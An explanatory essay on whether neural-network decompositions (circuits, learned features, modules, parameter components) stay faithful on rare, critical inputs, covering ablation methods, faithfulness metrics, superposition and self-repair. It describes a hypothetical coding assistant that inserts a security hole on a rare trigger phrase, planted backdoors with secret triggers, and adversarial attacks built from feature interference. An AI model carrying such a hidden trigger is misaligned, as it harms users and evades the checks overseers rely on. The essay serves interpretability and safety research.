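# Whether decompositions of neural networks hold on rare, critical inputs

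## What it means to divide a neural network into parts

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers automatically until the function gives useful outputs, which leaves the developers with a working system but no description of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to supply that description. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. The first step produces a decomposition, a division of a trained network into parts that researchers analyse separately and that together should account for the network's behaviour.

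Researchers find a decomposition by running the network on a set of inputs, called the discovery set, and usually check it on more inputs of the same kind. The inputs that matter most for safety may be rare and look quite different. Whether the decomposition still holds on those inputs depends first on what the researchers claimed about it.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a running sum. At each token position, the vector passes through a series of layers, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it.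 The paper calls this sum the residual stream. The layers communicate through the stream, which does no computing itself.

A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes how strongly to "attend" to each earlier position and copies information from those positions accordingly. The MLP works on one position at a time and passes the vector through many simple nonlinear units called neurons. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each possible token, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The numbers that flow through the network on a particular input are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed.

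Heads, neurons and layers are poor units for dividing a network, although they look like ready-made parts. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues recount. Attention heads do the same, and some representations seem to span several layers. Researchers have therefore had to look for better ways to divide networks.

### The indirect object circuit

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Linguists call Mary the indirect object, and the task goes by the name of indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads that between them carry out a simple algorithm:

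1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first one and detect the repetition. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the Name Mover Heads' attention to John. The Name Mover Heads then attend mainly to Mary and copy her name to the output. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads provide a second way of detecting the repetition. Negative Name Mover Heads make the correct answer less likely, perhaps to guard against confident mistakes. Backup Name Mover Heads do not normally move the name, but when Wang and colleagues disabled every Name Mover Head, the backup heads took over, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%.

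### Removing parts and measuring the difference

Disabling a part in this way is called ablation. The experimenter replaces the part's output with something uninformative and observes the effect downstream. The replacement can be zero, but later components may rely on the part's usual average output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero. They instead used the part's average output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which kept the information about grammar and removed the information about which name repeats. A third option, resample ablation, uses the part's output on a different input.

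To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over more than 100,000 sentences GPT-2 small averages 3.56, and a difference of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The measure ignores every other word in the vocabulary. KL divergence takes in all of them. If the full network gives token $i$ the probability $P_i$ and the ablated network gives it $Q_i$, then

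$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the full network gives Mary 90% and John 10%, and an ablated version gives them 60% and 40%. The KL divergence is 0.23 and the logit difference drops from 2.2 to 0.4. Accuracy does not change at all, since Mary still comes first.

### Four kinds of decomposition

The oldest idea is the module, a group of units or a subspace of activations (a set of directions in the activation vectors) that serves one function largely independently of the rest of the network. If a group of units handles French, ablating it should harm the network's performance on French text but not on English text. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, a philosophical defence of the field, ask for an account of a network's "functional organisation".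 They count any structure that achieves a specific function as a component, even if it is spread over many neurons. Some modularity has to exist for any decomposition to work. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, say that a network that used all its mechanisms equally on every input would have no separable parts to find.

A circuit is narrower because it includes only a subset of the network's components and connections, which carries out one task, as the 26 heads do. It doesn't explain anything else the network can do. Wang and colleagues picked out heads at particular token positions, while much later work picks out edges, the individual connections by which one component's output reaches another.

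Researchers can train a second, smaller network to supply learned features, which replace the original network's own units as its parts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and in many cases a person can recognise what a feature stands for. A transcoder imitates the computation of an MLP. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* describes it as a wider MLP in which few units are active at a time. Replacing the real MLPs with transcoders produces a replacement model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built one for an 18-layer language model, and its most likely next token agreed with the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts that excluded easy cases. To study a single prompt, they add back the error term, which is the part of each activation that the features fail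 to reconstruct, and hold the attention patterns fixed. This guarantees that the outputs match exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence about other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the two networks may be using different mechanisms even on the prompt being studied.

Modules, circuits and features mostly sort what happens when the network runs, whereas parameter components divide the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 very simple matrices that, with a small remainder, add up to the originals. About 10,000 of these pieces have any effect, and the model needs an average of 205 at each token position. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example that the weights may encode that Paris is the capital of France, and one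 should be able to delete this fact without harm on a prompt where it plays no role. Under this method, every combination of unneeded pieces must be removable, so it searches for combinations that break the rule. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) presents a related method, which looks for directions in which changing the weights strongly alters the output on some inputs and barely affects it on the others.

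### The claim they share

Behind all four stands one kind of statement. Write $f(x)$ for the full network's output on input $x$, and $f_C(x; a)$ for its output when only the chosen parts $C$ stay intact and an ablation $a$ replaces the rest. Then the claim is

$$\text{for every } x \in D:\qquad d\big(f_C(x;a),\, f(x)\big)\le \varepsilon ,$$

where $D$ is a set of inputs, $d$ a measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a robust circuit in almost exactly these terms. The other decompositions need small adjustments. For learned features, $C$ is the set of features and the discarded remainder is the error term. For parameter components, $C$ changes with each input, and the inequality has to hold for every permitted ablation $a$.

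The claim "these 26 heads perform indirect object identification" therefore can't be tested until someone specifies $D$, the ablation, the measure and the tolerance. Published papers choose these four very differently. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), for instance, sets everything outside the circuit to zero and counts correct answers.

| Work | Inputs $D$ | Ablation | Measure | Tolerance |
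|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | sentences from 15 templates | average over sentences with unrelated names | average logit difference | gap of 0.46 reported, against a full score of 3.56 |
| Chen and colleagues | prompts for one task | zero | average accuracy | a fixed permitted drop |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | general text | any full or partial removal of unneeded pieces | KL divergence | as small as training can make it |
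| Hadad and colleagues | every point in small regions around chosen inputs | fixed values | distance between output vectors | a fixed limit at every point |

The choice of $D$ matters most, and the words "for every" are easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues call a circuit faithful on $D$ when its average accuracy there is close to the full network's, and they infer that it is then faithful on any subset of $D$ to the same tolerance. This does not follow from an average, because all the errors may be in one small subset. It would follow if the limit held for each prompt, as their main theorem assumes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also scores its circuits by averages over a dataset. Success on $D$ does not single out one decomposition either. Chen and colleagues found two sets of connections in GPT-2 small, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each solve the indirect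 object task with 100% accuracy but share only 96 edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that when $D$ is a single input, two vastly different functions can happen to coincide on it.

The choice of ablation matters almost as much. Chen and colleagues note that circuits that work when the other components carry activations from altered inputs typically fail when those activations are replaced with zeros, because the altered-input activations still hold much of the original information. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a subtler problem. Two components may push the output in opposite directions and cancel, so removing both changes nothing and makes them look irrelevant, even though removing either one alone would change the output.

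Two reasonable measures of how closely a circuit matches the full model can disagree, as *Circuit Condensation* (2026) shows. Its circuits for the indirect object task have a median KL divergence of 0.048 from the full model and get 97.8% of answers right, against 99.6% for the original model. On another task, Agreement, the KL divergence is 0.254, about five times as large and the worst in the study, yet the median circuit is slightly more accurate than the original model (77.7% against 76.4%). The position at which the divergence is measured also matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures KL divergence only at the final token position, so it would miss a discrepancy earlier in the text.

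### Rare critical inputs

A rare critical input is one that seldom or never appears in the discovery set and on which a wrong account of the network would be harmful. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on passages that repeat both names, a pattern absent from the sentences on which they had found the circuit, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time. These passages are rare relative to the discovery set but not critical, since a wrong name in a sentence about a bottle of milk does no harm. Common inputs on which a wrong account would be harmful are a smaller problem, because ordinary testing will include them.

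Kästner and Crook discuss a case that comes close to meeting both conditions. CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing did not reveal this weakness. CLIP was not being used in a dangerous setting, but Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine a system with a similar weakness scanning airport luggage for weapons. Because testing every possible input in advance is usually impractical, they want an account of the internal workings that still holds on new inputs.

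To be useful for safety decisions, such an account has to be accurate on rare, dangerous inputs as well as ordinary ones. Suppose a coding assistant handles a million requests a day, and one request in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes it write a security hole into the program. A decomposition fitted to ordinary requests omits the components that respond to the phrase, so it predicts safe code every time. It is right on 9,999 requests in 10,000 but wrong on all 100 of the dangerous requests that arrive each day. Simply assuming that the assistant is harmless would produce the same record, so the decomposition is useless for deciding whether to release it.

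A decomposition's failure on rare, dangerous requests would barely raise its average error. If the KL divergence between the decomposition and the full network is 0.01 on ordinary requests and 10 on dangerous ones, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the mean over all requests is 0.011.

Suppose a second decomposition predicts a security hole in every dangerous request and also, wrongly, in 100 of every 9,999 ordinary ones. Its accuracy is only 99%, so it ranks below the first by average accuracy. But a reviewer who checked only the requests it flagged would find all 100 holes by reading 10,100 requests a day instead of a million.

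## How decompositions are checked on typical inputs

The usual way of checking a circuit goes back to Wang and colleagues' work on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They found a circuit of 26 heads and set out criteria that a circuit should meet. Researchers still use versions of these criteria, mostly with automatic tools instead of hand analysis.

### The standard check

A check begins with a template, a sentence with gaps. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 of them and filled the gaps at random with names, places and objects. The names come in one of two orders, ABBA or BABA, where B is the name that occurs twice and the final A is the right answer.

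The filled-in sentences are the clean prompts. Each has a corrupted counterpart that lacks the information the task depends on. Here the counterpart is a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

The experimenter then runs the network on the clean prompts while ablating everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues' circuit keeps only 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position, but they left every MLP in place. The model can't do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer, so their result is about 26 heads working with the MLPs.

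The next step is to score faithfulness. Write $y(M)$ for the full model's average logit difference on clean prompts, $y(C)$ for the circuit's, and $y_{\text{corrupt}}$ for the full model's on corrupted prompts. A common score is

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{y(C)-y_{\text{corrupt}}}{y(M)-y_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on corrupted prompts. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio without the corrupted baseline and got 87%.

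A faithful circuit may still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score. The completeness test catches this by removing the same set of components $K$ from the circuit and from the full model, and comparing what remains:

$$\big|\,y(C\setminus K)-y(M\setminus K)\,\big|.$$

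If $K$ is the sub-circuit that the researcher found, removing it leaves nothing of the circuit, while the full model still works using the other copy. The large difference between the two shows that the researcher missed that copy.

There are too many possible sets $K$ to try them all, so Wang and colleagues first tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and found only small differences. They then built sets one component at a time, choosing each component to increase the difference. This search found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score. The best-known circuit in the field therefore fails the completeness test under a targeted search, even though it looks complete under random sampling.

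Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contain no unnecessary components. For each component, the experimenter looks for a set $K$ of other components such that removing the component after removing $K$ noticeably changes the score. Every component in the 26-head circuit passed, although some changed the score by only about 1%.

Finally, the score has to be compared with something. Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit that lacked the backup and negative heads, and its gap from the full model was 0.1, against 0.46 for the circuit they proposed. Going by faithfulness alone, they would have chosen the less complete circuit. Researchers now more often compare a circuit with random subgraphs of equal size, because a circuit that keeps most of the network may do well whichever parts it keeps. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*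 (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports a circuit for the indirect object task in Llama-3.2-1B that keeps 371 of the model's 528 heads and MLPs. It scored 7.2 times as high as random subgraphs of that size, but the equivalent circuit in Gemma-2-2B scored only 1.2 times as high.

### What to put in place of a removed part

Zero ablation removes more than mean or resample ablation, which both leave in whatever stays constant across the prompts, such as the fact that a name comes next.

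Suppose a head outputs 4 on some sentences and 6 on others, and a later neuron works only if it receives at least 3. Zero ablation stops the neuron, even though the difference between 4 and 6 may not affect it. Mean ablation supplies 5, so the neuron still works. Now suppose the head outputs +1 or −1 and the neuron uses only the absolute value. Mean ablation supplies 0, which the neuron never normally receives, and may disrupt the network even though the sign has no effect. Resample ablation supplies +1 or −1, so it correctly changes nothing.

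*Causal Scrubbing*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, favours resampling, which replaces a component's value with its value on a random other input. The argument is roughly that researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, rather than that the network would run without it, and resampling tests this directly. However, the borrowed value also carries information from the other input, which may push the output towards a wrong answer, whereas an average might be more neutral.

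Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the right type of ablation depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Zero ablation suits a circuit that should include the components that decide a name comes next, while mean ablation suits one that only has to pick the name. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program, so nobody had to guess at the true circuit. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only positional information, which is the same for every string. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. An earlier study had given three circuit-finding algorithms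 lower scores because they used resample ablation while the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. When the two matched, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Causal scrubbing

The standard check does not change the circuit's own activations, so it can show that the Duplicate Token Heads are needed, but not that they detect duplicates. Causal scrubbing also tests the description of each part.

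Take a small network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the second number in the same way, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. Part C and the third number are supposed to be irrelevant. The test then runs as follows:

1. Pick an input, say (5, 6, 7).
2. Start at the output and work backwards. At each part that matters, switch to a random input on which the hypothesis gives that part the same value. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
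3. For each part that supposedly doesn't matter, such as C, use its activation on any random input.
4. Repeat many times, and compare the average performance with that of the untouched network.

If the hypothesis is right, this swapping should not worsen the model's performance. Redwood Research used the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance and on a two-layer language model.

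Causal scrubbing can't rule out every wrong hypothesis, as Redwood Research acknowledges. The swaps depend only on which inputs a part is supposed to treat alike, so "A checks whether the number is greater than 3" and "A checks whether the number is at most 3" pass or fail together. All the substitute activations also come from the chosen dataset, so a hypothesis can pass even if the part behaves differently on other inputs. The rigorous version is also hard to run because it follows every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left such tests out of their experiments for this reason.

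### How much the score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues counted six choices in an ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the network (heads or single neurons, for example);
- whether to cut components, connections or whole paths;
- what value to put in;
- which token positions to change;
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else.

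They compared seven published studies and found seven different combinations.

They then rescored the indirect object circuit under several combinations of ablation settings. Cutting connections instead of components raised the score substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit leaves out. Some settings produced scores above 100% or below 0%. The setting closest to the original hypothesis, which cuts connections at specific positions, had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did.

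Scores also depended on the prompts and were higher on BABA sentences than on ABBA ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) later reported the same pattern for circuits found separately on ABBA, BABA, mixed and passive sentences. All four scored higher on BABA than on ABBA, including the circuit found on ABBA sentences, which scored −0.12 on ABBA and 0.20 on BABA.

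A circuit's score also depends on whether the percentage is taken before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which here gives 100% because the circuit's errors on the two prompts cancel. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, with an average of 137.5%. In the real circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the percentages for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

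The problem persisted two years later. Seth and colleagues built CircuitKIT, a software library that runs several checks on the same circuit. To compute the patching score, the library replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from corrupted prompts. For the ablation score in the results below, it uses zeros instead. Seth and colleagues applied one circuit-finding method to six models and two tasks, the indirect object task and Greater-Than.

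| Model | Indirect object: patching | Indirect object: ablation | Greater-Than: patching | Greater-Than: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Patching recovery is at least 0.91 for all twelve circuits, while ablation scores range from 0.24 to 1.00. The Gemma circuit for the indirect object task is a failure by ablation, even though all twelve are excellent by patching. Circuits found on different samples of the same data shared 80% to 92% of their combined components, but this stability is consistent with a circuit being either excellent or a failure.

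Disagreement between tests is most worrying for a safety behaviour. Seth and colleagues looked for the circuit that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct uses to refuse harmful requests. The circuit recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests under patching, and it beat random subgraphs. But when everything outside the circuit was set to zero, it scored −2.61, meaning that it favoured complying with harmful requests more strongly than the full model favours complying with harmless ones. Some tools cut scores off at zero, which would have made this reversal look like an ordinary failure.

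### Checking modules

A claim about modules involves at least two functions, so testing it requires at least two tasks. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one brain region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned this into a score for neural networks. They ablate each module in turn and record how far accuracy drops on both tasks. The score is the smaller of the two intended drops (each module's on its own task) minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the result is negative. If ablating module A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B, and ablating module B lowers it by 50 on task B and 20 on task A, the score is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

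Researchers trained networks of 256 units on 11 simple cognitive tasks and tried to separate two of them: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with tanh units, a common type, no division of the units into groups worked well. The standard way of assigning units to tasks scored 0.00, and a search for a better assignment reached only 0.08, so a researcher who ablated only individual units would have concluded that these networks have no modules. But a module can also be a set of directions in activation space that run across many units. Rotating the space to find such modules raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation raised it to 0.47.

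The evidence for larger models is weaker. For vision and language models, Saha and colleagues looked at which images or sentences lie close together in each subspace. In one vision model, the "style" subspace was 16 times better than the "content" subspace at finding pictures in the same style. This shows that the two kinds of information can be read out separately, but not that the model uses them separately. They say that testing this would require removing the content subspace and seeing whether the model fails at recognising objects but can still judge texture. Even a full double dissociation compares average accuracies. If a module for task A is also essential to task B on a few unusual trials, those trials hardly change the average drop in task B accuracy when the module is removed.

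In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about work on classifiers. Researchers have split a classifier into one smaller network per class and judged the split successful when the reassembled version kept its test accuracy. But two classifiers with the same accuracy can have different boundaries between classes. A decomposition is most likely to go wrong on inputs near those boundaries, where a small change would alter the answer.

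Their test therefore uses the 20% of inputs on which the original network's top score has the smallest lead over the runner-up. The decomposed version may disagree with the original on at most 10% of these inputs. The parts must also be smaller than the original and sufficiently different from one another, because otherwise a method could pass by using nearly the same network for every class. One pruning method did this, with 1% disagreement and 99% overlap between parts.

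The decomposition of a language model that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes passed, with 5.2% disagreement. Decompositions of the same kind of model for news articles, with 21% disagreement, and of two image classifiers failed. Even in the one that passed, the part responsible for the worst of the 14 classes disagreed with the original on 51% of inputs near the boundary. Lee and colleagues accept this because the other parts usually compensate when the network is put back together. That is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the classifier, but it leaves anyone who wants to study that one part with a bad model of it.

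### One prompt in a thousand

Suppose a full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on each of 1,000 prompts. A circuit matches it exactly on 999 of them and completely reverses it on the last, scoring −3.5. The circuit is then as confident in the wrong name as the model is in the right one. Its average is

$$\frac{999\times 3.5-3.5}{1000}=3.493,$$

which is 99.8% of the full model's score. Accuracy is 99.9%. Nobody would reject a circuit over these numbers, and Wang and colleagues' circuit had a much larger gap. A gap of 0.46 leaves room for about 65 complete reversals in every 1,000 prompts, with a perfect match on all the others.

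In practice the reversal would be even harder to notice. If logit differences vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 1,000 prompts is uncertain by about 0.03, more than four times the 0.007 by which the reversal lowers it. The check may also miss the prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 causes this failure, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none, and a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance. Completeness and minimality don't help, since both compare averages. Lee and colleagues' focus on close calls wouldn't help either, because the full model is no less confident on this prompt than on the others. A percentile or a maximum would reveal the failure if the sample included the prompt.

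### What a passed check licenses

When a circuit passes the standard check, the researcher can conclude only that its average score stays within the reported gap for the templates, ablation and measure used. If the researcher scored the circuit on fresh prompts, the conclusion also covers other prompts from the same templates, within sampling error.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes how well an explanation fits the data available when it was made from how well it fits later data. It divides later data into more of the same and observations sought out to prove the explanation wrong. New sentences from an old template belong to the first kind. Rare critical inputs mostly belong to the second, so passing a test on typical inputs is weak evidence that a decomposition holds on them.

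Passing a check also doesn't reliably predict how the network will behave after someone edits it. Seth and colleagues used ten methods to rank the components of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by importance, then removed the lowest-ranked 30%. Methods with better patching scores tended to leave a less accurate model (a rank correlation of −0.78). They tested only one model on one task. When they stored the weights at lower precision instead of removing components, patching scores predicted little about accuracy, but ablation scores did predict which models stayed accurate. Someone who plans to remove a dangerous ability by deleting its circuit therefore has to test the edited model directly, even if the circuit scored well.

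## Why a decomposition can fail on inputs unlike those it was tested on

A decomposition can match its network on every tested input and still fail on a new one, for at least four reasons. The network may contain parts that stayed inactive during testing. Its features may interfere with one another when they occur together. Backup components may hide how much a part matters. Several different circuits may fit the test data equally well. These causes can overlap, but testers can look for a different sign of each.

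### Components that were never active

A dormant component has no measurable effect on the discovery set but becomes active on other inputs. Take a network with three inputs, each 0 or 1, that computes

$$y = a + 10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+t-2).$$

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If $t$ is 0 throughout the discovery set, the sum in the bracket never exceeds 0, so the second term is 0 and the circuit "$y=a$" is exact. When all three inputs are 1, the bracket equals 1, so the network outputs 11 while the circuit outputs 1.

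Ablation on the discovery set can't reveal the missing unit, because the unit outputs 0 on every input there, and zero, mean and resample ablation all replace 0 with 0. The completeness test also fails to detect it, because the unit stays at 0 whichever other parts the experimenter removes.

Suppose that $t$ is 1 on one input in 100,000, while $a$ and $b$ are each 1 half the time, independently of everything else. The error of 10 then occurs on one input in 400,000, and the average error is 0.000025. Even if $a$ and $b$ are always 1 when $t$ is 1, the average error is only 0.0001.

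The Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are a mild example of this failure. They took over when Wang and colleagues disabled the main heads, but *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) points out that on more general text they sometimes move names with nothing disabled. Describing them only as backups would therefore be wrong for ordinary text. A planted backdoor, which responds only to a secret trigger, is a more dangerous example of the same problem.

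A tester can look for dormant components before anything fails by inspecting the model's weights. The warning sign is a component outside the circuit that has large weights but an output that never changes across the discovery set. A narrow discovery set will produce a long list of these, since everything a model uses only for French will be constant on English prompts. A failing input gives a more specific sign, which is that a component outside the circuit takes a value it never took on the discovery set, and adding it back closes the gap between the circuit and the full model.

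### Features that share dimensions

A decomposition can also fail even when it includes every part. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a small network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely active. The network gives the features directions that are not at right angles to one another. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, which means that activating one feature changes the readings of others.

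To read a feature, a later part of the network projects the activation vector onto that feature's direction. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, a vector of length 1, the reading of feature $j$ is

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to separate a feature's own activation from the interference. For example, three features can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so that every product $v_j\cdot v_i$ is −0.5. Each feature is either absent (0) or present (1).

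| Features present | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Tests that present one feature at a time will give a perfect reading for each of the three. But when two features are present, a later unit that responds only to readings above 0.7 will miss both. When all three are present, the activation vector is zero, just as it is when none are.

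Training favours this arrangement because it rarely causes errors. Elhage and colleagues split the training loss by the number of features present and showed that, when features are rare, inputs with at most one feature get most of the weight in that loss. Suppose each of the triangle's three features is present 1% of the time, independently of the others. Exactly one is present on 2.9% of inputs, two on 0.03%, and all three on one input in a million. The average squared error, summed over the features, is about 0.00015. A network that stored two features at right angles and dropped the third would have an error about 65 times as large.

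Features that never occur together can overlap without causing errors. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls the result incidental interference and distinguishes it from interference between features that share a subspace because they are related. Incidental interference is harder to detect in testing, since the discovery set probably contains no example of the combination that would expose it.

An attacker can create the combination deliberately. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence, after passing the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They used the feature directions to calculate which small change to an input would best raise one class's score over another's. They then ran a standard attack, which adjusts the input step by step to increase the network's error. The attack's changes pointed in nearly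 the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be identical), whereas random changes scored about 0. Attacks on image classifiers with a similar narrow layer also had the predicted structure. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though not that it explains every such vulnerability.

Interference can also make an absent feature appear active. A network can learn a negative bias, a fixed amount subtracted from each reading, that cancels small overlaps. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that this works only while the total interference stays within a limit. If 20 features each overlap with an absent feature by 0.1 and the bias is −0.3, any three of them can be active without effect. If ten are active at once, the absent feature gets a reading of 0.7, which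 the next layer processes as if the feature were present.

Language models may have better protection against interference than a fixed bias provides. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) argues that a network computing in superposition has to correct interference, which requires it to treat feature directions differently from other directions. The paper measures this selectivity with an exponent. At an exponent of 2, the network could not single out more directions than it has dimensions. In a toy model, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true feature directions and fell towards 2 as the directions were rotated away from them. This makes interference less of a concern on familiar inputs, but training can shape the correction only on combinations of features that the training data contain, so it may fail on others.

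A related problem is that when features share dimensions, some pairs end up connected by accident. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal and preliminary note, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe these connections as real, but as noise for most purposes. They would like to filter them out, because the connections may be the main obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than one prompt at a time. They think alignment researchers can probably ignore these connections, but are not fully convinced.

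Filtering out accidental connections between features is difficult even on typical data. In the more realistic of the toy models, real and accidental connections overlap in size, so dropping the small ones doesn't work. Measuring how much the loss changes when each connection is removed would be more principled, but with tens of millions of features there are hundreds of trillions of pairs to test. This method would also discard a connection that matters only when two features are active together once in a million inputs, because removing it has almost no effect on the average loss.

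The sign of interference is that adding an unrelated feature changes a feature's reading, and removing the added feature restores it. In the triangle, removing feature 2 returns feature 1's reading from 0.5 to 1. Interference differs from the dormant-component case because there is no missing part to restore.

### Backup components

When other parts make up for the loss of an ablated component, its measured importance is too low. This is self-repair, and it can remove the wrong component from a circuit. Take a network with a signal $s$, a main component $p$, a backup $q$ and a rare input $r$:

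$$p=s,\qquad q=\mathrm{ReLU}(s-p-r),\qquad y=p+q.$$

On the discovery set, $s$ is 1 and $r$ is 0, so $p$ supplies the whole output. When the experimenter sets $p$ to zero, the backup $q$ rises from 0 to 1 and the output doesn't change. $p$ therefore appears unnecessary, and a circuit that drops it and keeps $q$ gets a perfect score on this set. When $r$ is 1, the full network still outputs 1 because $r$ doesn't affect $p$, but the circuit outputs 0 because $r$ blocks $q$.

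Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, with the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. They ran this comparison on every head of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, over a million tokens of general text. For many heads, later parts of the network made up some of the loss. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, which means the model did better without the head.

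The parts that compensate for a removed attention head also vary from input to input. For one head in a smaller model, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token where compensation was strongest. No neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of those tokens. An importance score measured on one set of prompts therefore depends on neurons that may not compensate on another set.

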